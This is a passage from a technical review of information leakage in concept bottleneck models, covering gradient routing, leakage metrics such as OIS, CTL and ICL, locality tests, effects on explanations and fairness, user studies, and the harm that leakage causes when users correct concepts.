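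Rejecting a digit that the model has never learned is sensible, but rejection does little to prevent leakage on familiar inputs. The one-unit knee models leaked on X-rays of the same kind as those in their training data, and a rule designed to reject only unfamiliar inputs would have accepted most of these X-rays.

The mismatch account also doesn't explain all the evidence. Marconato and colleagues say that leakage occurs when the fixed factors depend statistically on the ones that vary, so the better a dimension matches its own factor, the more it reveals about the fixed ones. But in dSprites, position is independent of shape, size and rotation, and the leakage was far larger than on digits. More likely, the encoder had never learned to ignore position, because position hardly varied during training.

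### Splitting a code by controlling its gradients

A developer can try to control what each part of the latent code learns instead of rejecting inputs. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) did this with an autoencoder that compresses handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They aimed to represent the digits 0 to 4 in the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 in the last 16. When the network trained on a 3, for example, they blocked the reconstruction gradients that would pass through the last 16 numbers, but the decoder still received all 32. They also penalised the absolute size of the numbers, which pushed unneeded ones towards zero.

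Blocking gradients would probably not be enough without this penalty. Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on only one group of digits and found that a decoder could also accurately reconstruct the other group from the autoencoder's codes. An encoder's codes can therefore carry information about digits it was not trained on, much as the GlanceNet's did.

To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone, without changing the code during this training. The decoder reproduced the digits 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly the same for every image. The results hardly varied across 20 runs.

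This is better evidence than sample pictures from the model's own decoder, because the new decoder could learn to use whatever information was there. But it was trained to minimise average pixel error, so it could miss faint traces of information that a classifier would detect. Cloud and colleagues conclude only that most of the information about 0 to 4 is gone from that half.

This version of the method also separates groups of images rather than properties within an image. Each digit belongs to one group or the other, but every photograph of a face has both an expression and lighting. Sending whole photographs to different parts of the code therefore cannot separate expression from lighting.

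Cloud and colleagues also tried to assign a single dimension to one word. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, wherever the next word was "California", blocked the gradients to all but one dimension of the model's internal vector in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that dimension. The next closest, excluding variants of "California", were "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida".

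They see this spread as an advantage because it lets a developer isolate a broad topic with only a few labels. But anyone who reads the dimension as a measure of "California" alone would sometimes mistake another state for California.

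## How can leakage be detected and measured?

Concept accuracy cannot reveal leakage because it ignores how a unit's values vary on each side of the threshold. The AUC compares values without rounding them, but it can also miss leakage. The invented unit for c₁ has values of 0.1 and 0.3 when the concept is absent, and 0.9 both times it is present. Its AUC is perfect because both values for "present" are higher than both values for "absent".

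Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, trained two identical CBMs on dSprites images, in which five yes-or-no concepts determine the label. In one training set, each image had a 75% chance of a background colour that matched its class. On test images without these colours, both models predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy, but the model trained with colours predicted the label poorly. Its head must have relied on something in the units besides the concepts.

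Models with similar concept accuracy can also differ deeper in the network. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue sort an image network's filters (its pattern detectors) into groups, then score whether each group responds to one main concept and whether the filters for a concept sit together in one group. On the bird photographs, a CBM and a CEM had concept accuracies of 90.8% and 91.5%, but scores of 0.50 and 0.36. Each figure comes from a single training run. The score describes the filters, not the information in the concept units, so it can complement a leakage measure but cannot replace one.

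### Comparing task accuracies

The simplest test compares the model's task accuracy with that of a concept oracle. If the model does better, it leaks, as the one-unit knee models did. The oracle has to be as accurate as possible, because a weak one makes a model that doesn't leak look leaky. So Saralajew and colleagues tried a logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on the bird annotations, and used the best result. Annotation errors also weaken the oracle. If the true concepts already determine the label, the test cannot detect leakage, because the oracle can reach 100% accuracy and no model can exceed that.

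A developer can also train one head on the units' soft values and another on the same values rounded to 0 or 1, then compare their accuracy. Rounding removes leaked information, but it also removes information about uncertainty. A value of 0.6 indicates that the encoder's prediction of the concept is uncertain, which the head can legitimately use. The drop in accuracy can therefore overstate leakage. It can also understate leakage, because hard units may still reveal the label, as they can with the species-level bird concepts.

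*Measuring What Matters* describes a version of this test for a finished model. Its benchmark contains artificial pictures of robots, whose body parts determine their type by a known rule. The researchers intervened on several models by supplying each model's own concept answers, rounded at 0.5, as if a user had checked the concepts and agreed. Rounding leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so a model that relies only on those answers should stay equally accurate. They then repeated the interventions with the true values.

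When a language model had chosen the concepts, a CBM lost 7.8 points on the affected robots both with its own answers and with the true ones. This suggests that its accuracy depended on something in the scores other than the concept values. A CEM trained on the concepts in the rule lost 16.4 points with its own answers but gained 18.0 with the true ones. The 16.4-point loss alone would have suggested that this model hardly used its concepts. The researchers intervened mainly where a changed answer was likely to change the prediction, so some of these losses may come from discarding legitimate uncertainty about the concepts.

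### Probes and impurity scores

A probe is a small model trained to predict one thing from another, such as concept j from unit i. Detecting leakage requires comparing the probe's accuracy with a baseline, because related concepts predict one another even when the units don't leak.

The oracle impurity score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, has such a baseline. For every pair of concepts, a small neural network predicts the true value of concept j from unit i, and πᵢⱼ is its AUC. A second network makes the same prediction from the true value of concept i, with an AUC of π*ᵢⱼ. With k concepts,

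OIS = (2/k) · √( Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ − π*ᵢⱼ)² )

The score runs from 0 to 1. If we add a clean unit for c₂ to the invented unit for c₁, an ideal probe predicts c₂ from the c₁ unit with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 from the true c₁. The other three differences are zero, so the OIS is 0.375.

The researchers tested the score on 3,000 artificial examples with five mildly related concepts. In the clean version, each unit took a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and drew the value from the matching band. Each unit's value was therefore enough to identify all five concepts.

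The OIS rose from 4.7% for the clean units to 22.6% for the impure ones. Four standard scores from research on latent variable models changed by less than half a point. One of them, the mutual information gap, should in principle detect this kind of code. But programs often calculate it by sorting values into 20 equal bins, each 0.05 wide, and a single bin would contain all 16 bands.

The OIS also missed much of the surplus. In this dataset, a true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58, while a perfect probe would predict it from any impure unit with an AUC of 1. All 20 pairs would then differ by 0.42, giving an OIS of about 75%. The probes evidently could not decode most of the narrow bands. Probing can show that a unit contains information but cannot rule it out, because the probe may be too weak to find it.

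The OIS can also be high without leakage. It squares each difference, so a unit that predicts its own concept badly raises the score just as surplus information does. Three hard units that each predict their own concept with an AUC of 0.9, and reveal nothing else, would score (2/3) · √(3 × 0.1²), or about 0.12. Squaring also makes random errors in the probes add up instead of cancelling.

Parisini and colleagues found that the OIS was above zero for hard models on every dataset they tried, often about as high as for models with substantial leakage. It also varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, because each new set of probes trains differently. These findings cast some doubt on a result from the original paper, where making a CBM's encoder smaller raised its OIS and lowered its concept accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the rise to extra information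 in the units, but part of it may reflect missing information about the units' own concepts.

Their second measure, the niche impurity score (NIS), measures information spread over several units. For each concept, a classifier predicts the concept using only the units whose correlation with it does not exceed a threshold. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 is supposed to mean that these units contain no information about the concept.

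However, the NIS doesn't subtract the information that the true concepts carry about one another, so related concepts raise it even if every unit is clean. In the artificial test, the clean units scored 66%, close to the impure units' 72%. Parisini and colleagues found that hard models had a high NIS and that, between models with similar accuracy, the leakier one tended to have the lower NIS.

Researchers still use both scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites the lowest OIS and NIS as evidence that its training method reduces leakage, even with many concepts removed. The same paper also reports more accurate concept predictions, which could themselves lower the OIS.

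A probe of this kind doesn't show whether the head uses the information. In the robot benchmark, some test robots had foot types absent from training. A probe trained on a CEM's concept vectors for these robots could tell pointed feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar foot types was 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the training run. The head had also learned only from familiar types, and its output changed much less with the shape of the unfamiliar feet. The vectors contained the information in a form that the head could barely use.

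### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turned the two kinds of leakage into scores. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) of a unit is the extra information it carries about the label, as a share of the label's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y) )

The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) compares two units with their two true concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) · H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) · H(Cⱼ)) )

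A model's overall scores are averages over its units and pairs of units.

For the invented unit 1, I(Ĉ₁; Y) is 0.811 bits, I(C₁; Y) is 0.311 bits and H(Y) is 0.811 bits, so its CTL is (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.616. The clean unit 2 has a CTL of 0. Unit 1 reveals c₂ half the time, so the two units share 0.5 bits. Unit 1 takes its three values with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Unit 2 has an entropy of 1 bit. The true concepts share no information, so the ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41.

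In this example, we know every probability. With a real network, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes, researchers can only estimate these quantities or use substitutes, because units take continuous values and often have many dimensions. Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on nearest neighbours. For each example, it finds the third-closest other example, counting two examples as close only if they are close in both variables. It then counts how many examples lie within that distance in each variable separately. If there are N examples and the two counts are n₁ and n₂, the estimate is

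I ≈ ψ(3) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the variables are unrelated, many examples are close in one variable but not in the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is near zero. If they are strongly related, the counts are low and the estimate is high.

This method can distinguish two tight clusters of values even if the clusters are close together. It would miss a bit stored in the fifth decimal place of a unit whose values vary widely, because examples with similar values would have unrelated bits.

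The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, the rule doesn't determine which model leaks more. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied the scores to a group of similarly accurate models that a training penalty had pushed to make different concept predictions. The penalty might have encouraged the models to differ by storing surplus information, but neither score was higher.

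### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

Parisini and colleagues validated their scores against a separate sign of leakage, the intervention score. This is the accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the true concepts. A large difference means that the model's own head relies on information that the true concepts don't contain.

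For example, a head that outputs "yes" whenever the invented unit 1 exceeds 0.2 gets every label right. Given the true concepts, it gets only 75% right, because it outputs "no" when c₂ alone is present. A new head would get 100%, so the intervention score is 0.25. But if the original head also outputs "yes" whenever unit 2 exceeds 0.5, the intervention score is 0, although unit 1 leaks just as much. Parisini and colleagues therefore take a bad result under intervention as proof of leakage, but not a good result as proof that there is none.

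The researchers trained at least 60 soft and logit CBMs on each of eight datasets, with different values of λ, and correlated the leakage scores with the intervention score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a leakage score and the intervention score rise together perfectly.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coordinates, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three coordinates, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
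| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Computer-generated rooms, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Computer-generated rooms, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the OIS on every dataset, though only slightly on the rooms with unrelated concepts. Its correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets, compared with five for ICL and three for the OIS. All three scores did worse when the concepts were more strongly related. On the skin lesion dataset, CTL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score (0.49² = 0.24).

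These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. The models differed mostly in λ, and a low λ harms the concept predictions, increases leakage and makes interventions less effective. Any measure that falls as λ rises would therefore correlate with the intervention score to some extent. The intervention score also misses some leakage, so a better leakage measure would not necessarily correlate with it more closely.

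CTL and ICL also passed a second test, in which they were close to zero for hard models. This is partly due to their formulas. A hard unit that makes random mistakes usually carries less information about the label than the true concept does, so the difference is negative and the formula sets CTL to 0.

### What the formulas can hide

Replacing negative differences with 0 can also hide leakage, because a unit's errors about its own concept can offset a substantial amount of it. Parisini and colleagues, however, interpret a negative difference as poor concept learning rather than leakage, as does *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which applies the scores to diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome.

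Suppose a hard unit for c₁ in the invented example is wrong at random 10% of the time. It then provides 0.172 bits about the label, instead of the true concept's 0.311. The encoder could add as much as 0.14 bits of other information about the label before CTL rises above 0. This amount could be large in medical images, where concepts are often hard to identify.

A developer could avoid this problem by holding the concept fixed, as the minimality condition does, and estimating I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ). This quantity is 0 for the unit with random mistakes and 0.5 bits for the leaking unit 1.

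ICL divides by the entropies of the units, which causes a similar problem. Suppose two true concepts each have an entropy of 1 bit and share 0.2 bits of information, while their units each have an entropy of 2 bits because they are noisier. The units could share 0.4 bits, twice as much as the concepts do, and the ICL would still be 0.4/2 − 0.2/1 = 0. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) subtracts first and then divides by the units' entropies, which gives (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Because the formulas differ, ICL values from different papers are not always comparable. The entropy of a continuous unit also depends on how finely one measures it, so the estimator's settings affect the result.

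An average score can hide a single leaky unit. If one of 112 units had a CTL of 0.616 and the others scored 0, the model's average would be only 0.0055. Parisini and colleagues calculated scores for individual concepts and found that leakage was often uneven across them. They suggest using these scores to judge how risky it is to intervene on each concept.

The estimates get worse when a concept is represented by a vector instead of a single number. If 10,000 examples are spread evenly along a line, a segment that holds three of them covers 0.03% of the line's length. If they are spread evenly in 16 dimensions, a box that holds three covers 60% of each coordinate's range, so even the nearest neighbours are far away. This is why Parisini and colleagues could not apply CTL and ICL to a CEM's vectors.

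### Measuring all the units together

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a measure that treats all the units as one group:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Leakage can be measured as the information that the units together add about the label when all the true concepts are known. To estimate it, researchers train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the units. The estimate is the first classifier's average cross-entropy loss minus the second's. The method also works for vectors, since a classifier can take any number of inputs.

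On average, a classifier's loss can't be lower than the entropy it estimates, so a weak first classifier makes leakage look larger than it is, and a weak second one makes it look smaller. Both classifiers must also give realistic probabilities, because an overconfident classifier has a high loss even if most of its answers are right. The researchers rescaled the outputs on separate data to correct for overconfidence.

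The researchers tested the measure on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 input features. Some features determined the concepts, and the others leaked into the units and helped determine the label. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimate fell in nearly every setting when they did this. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates. Random forests were the least reliable and often produced negative estimates, although the true value cannot be negative. The researchers also trained joint CBMs on artificial data, and the estimate fell as λ rose.

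This shows that the measure usually rises and falls with leakage, but not that its values are accurate. The researchers controlled how many features leaked, but did not compare the estimates with a known number of bits or test the measure on real data.

Another limitation is that the measure detects only information that the full set of true concepts lacks. In the invented example, c₁ and c₂ determine the label, so H(Y | C) is 0 and the measured leakage must be 0, although unit 1 carries 0.5 bits of information about c₂. The measure would be 0 for any complete concept set, however much the units leak about one another's concepts.

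### Information split between two units

CTL, ICL and the OIS have the opposite limitation, because they measure one or two units at a time. Another invented example shows what they can miss.

Let the label y and the two concepts be mutually independent fair coins. From the image, the encoder computes y and extracts an irrelevant random bit r, such as whether the brightness of one pixel is odd. Each unit represents its own concept correctly but sometimes shifts its value slightly. Unit 1 shifts when r is 1, and unit 2 shifts when r XOR y is 1, that is, when exactly one of r and y is 1.

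The shift in unit 1 reveals only r, which is unrelated to the label. The shift in unit 2 is also useless alone, because it is equally likely for either label. But a head that compares the two shifts can compute y exactly, since y is 1 when only one unit has shifted and 0 otherwise. The shifts are independent, so the two units share no information either.

This table shows what each test would find with ideal estimates:

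| Test | Unit 1 leaks, unit 2 is clean | Information split between units |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Task accuracy above the concept oracle | 0 points | 50 points |
| OIS | 0.375 | 0 |
| Average CTL | 0.31 | 0 |
| ICL | 0.41 | 0 |
| Intervention score | 0 or 0.25, depending on the head | 0 |
| I(Y; Ĉ \| C) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The tests on single units and pairs detect only the first case, and the tests on the whole set of units detect only the second. The intervention score is 0 in the second case because the model's own head and a head trained on the true concepts both perform at chance when given the true concepts.

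Training is unlikely to produce exactly this code, because neither shift lowers the task loss without the other, but weaker forms are more plausible. In the experiments with random concepts, the gap between soft and hard models grew with the number of concepts, because the head combined small amounts of information from many units. A model with a hundred units could therefore have a low average CTL and still leak a lot in total.

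### When the label does not pass through the units

All these scores describe the concept units, but some models make their predictions without them. The researchers behind *Measuring What Matters* calculated CTL and ICL for four designs trained on the robot pictures:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |

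These results come from one training run. ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a random vector to express uncertainty, has the highest leakage scores, and ECBM appears almost free of leakage. But until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the label from an encoding of the image, not from its concept predictions. Surplus information in those predictions would not help with the task, so training is unlikely to add it. A developer who chose the model with the lowest leakage scores would therefore pick ECBM, even though its displayed concepts play no part in its initial prediction.

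Saralajew and colleagues detect leakage by testing whether a model's task predictions can be reconstructed from the concept scores it shows to users. They give a new classifier only these scores. If it does much worse than the model, the model must be using other information. On the bird photographs, they could not reconstruct the predictions of a concept embedding model (CEM) this way, because its vectors contained information about the species that the scores lacked.

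However, good reconstruction does not show that the concepts explain the predictions. If the displayed scores leak information about the species, the new classifier can succeed by using that information.

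## What does leakage do to explanations?

A CBM explains a prediction by showing which concepts it found in the input, often with the head's weight for each. A reader may use this to judge what the input contains, what the model based its prediction on, or what matters for the task in the world. When a unit leaks, the displayed concepts can all be correct and still mislead the reader about what the model based its prediction on and what matters for the task in the world.

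Suppose c₁ in the earlier invented example is "fever", c₂ is "rash" and the label is "see a doctor", which applies to anyone with either symptom. The leaking fever unit is 0.1 for patients with neither symptom and at least 0.3 for everyone else, so a head that checks only whether this unit exceeds 0.2 predicts every label correctly.

For a patient with only a rash, the screen correctly shows "fever: no", "rash: yes" and "see a doctor". But the head gives the rash unit no weight, so an explanation based on weights attributes the answer to the fever unit, even though the patient has no fever. Anyone who used the weights to study the illness would conclude that rashes don't matter, although the true rule treats the two symptoms alike.

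Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model reached its prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation: a model raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the unit for "young". The person in the picture may well be young, so the explanation can look correct.

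*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* shows a similar effect in a model that sorts illustrated news articles into sport, food, music and technology. Early in training, the unit for "athletic performance" was highest for sport, as expected, but its values also differed clearly between food, music and technology, which have equally little to do with athletics. The concept error was still large then, so the unit may just have learned its concept badly. In the same kind of model, poorly predicted concepts also leaked more information about the task, so a reader can face both poor concept prediction and leakage.

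### Which concepts seem to matter

Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether bird models give each concept the importance it should have. They scored each concept's contribution to the predicted species by applying integrated gradients to the head. This method moves the input gradually from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up how much each part contributes to the change in the output. They then compared the scores with those of a concept oracle.

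Margeloiu and colleagues report the agreement as R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. It was 0.47 between the oracle and the sequential model, but only 0.24 between the oracle and the joint model. They conclude that the joint model uses its concepts as proxies for information about the species.

Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, but it may not explain all of it. Many bird concepts are redundant. If black wings and black tails always occurred together in the labels, one head could put all its weight on the wing and another on the tail, and both would make the same predictions. The sequential and joint models agreed even less with each other (0.07) than either did with the oracle. The paper does not report the agreement between two oracles trained from different random starting values, which would be a useful baseline.

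Artificial tasks avoid this problem because researchers know how much each concept should matter. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports that in the three-coordinate experiment, where all three concepts count equally, the learned head made the concept for x look more important than it is.

The paper's test of concept whitening gives a starker example. The concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" are equally important for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but the final layer gave their axes weights of 0.874 and 0.056. A reader would conclude that the first concept matters about 16 times as much. These weights come from one training run, and they are comparable only if the values they multiply vary by similar amounts. Leakage could still explain the gap, because the final layer can give the second axis little weight if the other axes carry the same information.

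As the experiments with random concepts showed, a unit's usefulness to the head is an equally poor guide to the world.

### Where a unit gets its information

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a unit's prediction, for photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods they tried picked out the leg for "leg colour".

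The saliency maps looked much the same for the independent model, so they can't be evidence of the leakage that joint training causes. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept models.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the input instead. A concept's local region is the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it, such as the tail for "tail colour". If an encoder respects locality, changes elsewhere should not affect its prediction. They tested this in three ways:

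- **Adversarial changes:** an algorithm searches for the change outside the local region that moves the concept prediction furthest.
- **Natural changes:** the researchers compare an image with others in which the concept has the same value, and record the largest difference in the prediction.
- **Masking:** they black out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

The adversarial test used artificial images of triangles and squares, in which the shape at one position gives no information about the shape at another. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly. Yet changes outside the local region moved the predictions by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Raman and colleagues call this quantity "locality leakage", but it measures how sensitive a prediction is to these changes, not how much surplus information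 the unit holds. The search can also produce images unlike those the model would receive in use.

Masking part of an image is closer to ordinary use. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant part moved the concept prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an irrelevant part moved it by 0.107. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the researchers covered the tail, presumably because the encoder inferred it from the head and body. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095, so the relevant region mattered more.

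Raman and colleagues also give a theorem that explains why encoders can manage without the relevant region. Suppose that s values of other concepts each reveal the concept in question with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each of them occurs in at least a share β of the images. An encoder can then predict the concept from the others alone, with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, the error is at most about 8%. The second term, the probability that none of the cues occurs, is correct only if the cues occur independently. It therefore helps to train on varied combinations of concepts, and in the experiments this made predictions more stable under natural changes.

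Raman and colleagues emphasise that using a correlated cue is different from leaking. If a bird's body and tail always have the same colour, an encoder can read the tail colour from the body and output exactly 0 or 1. The unit then carries no information beyond the tail colour, but it fails the masking test. Another unit might depend only on the tail and take slightly higher values when the tail is forked. It would pass the masking test but leak information about the tail's shape.

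The two faults mislead a reader in different ways. With a correlated cue, the head does rely on an estimate of the tail colour, but the estimate will be wrong for a bird with an unusual tail. With leakage, the estimate may be right while the head relies on something else.

A model can therefore do better on one of these problems and worse on the other. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs, partly because the adversarial changes moved their predictions less (0.72, compared with 1.00 for an ordinary seven-layer CBM). But the tests measure only the predicted probability of each concept, not the vectors that can pass surplus information to the CEM's head. On the bird photographs, the CEM's predictions also moved by nearly the same amount whether the mask covered the relevant part (0.035) or an irrelevant one (0.034).

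### Tumour grade and metastases

Parisini and colleagues describe how leakage could mislead a doctor. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, but no concept records this. If the image contains some trace of the spread, joint training can encode it in the unit for tumour grade.

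The model could then display the same correct grade for two patients but give them different recommendations. The doctor would see no reason for the difference and might invent one, for example that one tumour is a borderline case. The recommendation could even be better than one based on grade alone, but the doctor can't check whether the model is right about the metastases without knowing that they affected the recommendation. A partial explanation can still be useful, but this one doesn't show that anything is missing.

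The example is hypothetical. It shows how an incomplete concept set could cause harm, not how often this happens in hospitals.

### Gender without gendered concepts

Leakage also matters to anyone who uses a concept list to check whether a model is fair. If the list contains only objects and places, a reader might assume that gender can't affect the prediction. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of people engaged in 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. GPT-3 generated nearly 2,000 concepts, and CLIP scored them.

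Researchers measured bias amplification by first testing how well one can guess a person's gender from the activity that the model predicts. They then added random errors to the true activity labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and subtracted how well one can guess gender from those labels. A positive result means that the model's mistakes correlate with gender more than chance would explain.

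| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Network without concepts, debiased | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| CBM with few non-zero weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| CBM that keeps only the highest concept scores | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM that keeps only the highest concept scores, debiased | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary CBM, in the third row, amplified bias almost as much as the network without concepts. Tong and colleagues suspect leakage because most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender. They trained a CBM to predict gender to find the concepts most closely tied to it. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal".

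When they removed the most biased concepts and retrained the model, it did not become fairer. They propose that the retrained head got the same information from the remaining scores. This is plausible, since CLIP scores carry much more information than whether a concept is present, but the experiment doesn't establish it. They removed at most about 50 concepts, and many of the remaining concepts may be legitimately related to gender. Setting the removed concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, lowered bias amplification by only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

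The debiased models were trained against an adversary that tried to predict gender from their output. Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias from the first row of the table to the last. Debiasing the network without concepts already reduces bias by 17%, so the concept layer contributes only part of the gain. The measure also covers only predicted activities. A low value would show that the outcome is fairer, but it would not show that the displayed concepts explain the outcome.

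For one photograph, the model correctly predicted "frying", and its largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". In all, 332 concepts contributed. Keeping only the 25 largest contributions changed the prediction to "cooking". The other 307 together were about as large as the top eight. This alone does not prove leakage, because many small, legitimate pieces of evidence could also add up to a decisive amount. Either way, a reader who saw only the largest contributions would not know why the model chose "frying" over "cooking".

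### What people do with the explanations

Two recent studies gave CBMs to people as decision aids. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 705 participants either identified fraudulent emails or told two species of sparrow apart. Some worked alone, while others saw the model's answer by itself, with six concepts, or with six concepts they could change. The model was right about 80% of the items.

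| Support | Emails: participants' accuracy | Sparrows: participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task compared with seeing the answer alone. It did help with emails that the model misclassified, where participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. In the sparrow task, participants who actually changed concepts reached 86%, significantly more than the answer-only group, though they may also have been more motivated.

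Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 lay people playing blackjack. Among the blackjack players, concept explanations increased accuracy and agreement with the model. The dermatology participants agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they left its concepts alone, although it was correct on only 70% of the images in the study. Furby and colleagues interpret this as excessive trust. But these participants probably left the concepts alone when they already agreed with the model, and there was no comparison group without explanations.

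Neither study measured leakage or compared a leaking model with one without leakage. Bogani and colleagues trained the head on true concept values, so it could not learn to use extra information. But their screen showed each concept only as detected or not detected, while the head received a graded score. They warned participants that the same displayed concepts could therefore lead to different answers.

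An exploratory analysis of the sparrow task suggests why leakage might be harder for people to handle than ordinary mistakes. Among participants who couldn't change the concepts, those who saw more concept errors tended to reject the model's correct answers more often. This trend was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the trend among participants who could change the concepts. Seeing errors may make people more cautious, but a leaking unit can still display the right concept, so people may not see an error.

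## What happens when someone corrects a leaking unit?

When a user confirms or changes a concept, the program sets that concept's unit to a fixed value and reruns the head but not the encoder. Every other unit keeps its value. The new value depends only on the user's answer, so it replaces the encoder's estimate of the concept and erases any extra information in the unit.

For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues grouped related concepts, so one answer to "what colour is the wing?" set all the wing-colour units at once. They overwrote a unit only if the relevant part of the bird was visible.

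### Erased information and unused units

In the invented medical example, the head outputs "see a doctor" whenever the fever unit exceeds 0.2, and it is right for everyone.

Suppose a nurse now enters whether each patient has a fever. The unit's value changes from 0.9 to 1 for patients with a fever and from 0.1 to 0 for patients with neither symptom. Neither change affects the head's output. For patients with only a rash, the value changes from 0.3 to 0, and the head no longer sends them to a doctor. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although the unit had predicted fever correctly for every patient and the nurse made no mistakes.

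The nurse erased the only trace of the rash that the head used. The rash unit still correctly shows "yes", but the head gives it no weight. This causes a different failure when the encoder misses a faint rash. Both units are then close to 0, and the head wrongly outputs "no need to see a doctor". A nurse who notices the rash can set its unit to 1, but the output stays the same.

Parisini and colleagues trained models on this task, in which the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. A hard model's accuracy rose steadily as they corrected its concepts. Soft models responded worse, and the one with the weakest concept supervision (λ = 0.01) responded worst. In that model, the first unit's values followed the task label more closely than the unit's own concept.

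A correction can even push the answer in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the encoder gave dogs 0.94 for fur and 0.96 for tail. The head multiplied fur minus tail by 200, and a positive score meant "cat". If a user confirms that a dog has fur, the fur value becomes 1 and the score becomes 200 × (1 − 0.96) = 8, so the model outputs "cat" with a probability of 99.97%. If the user also confirms the tail, the score is 0 and each animal gets a probability of 50%.

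Verghese and colleagues call this kind of damage intervention harm. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define it as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

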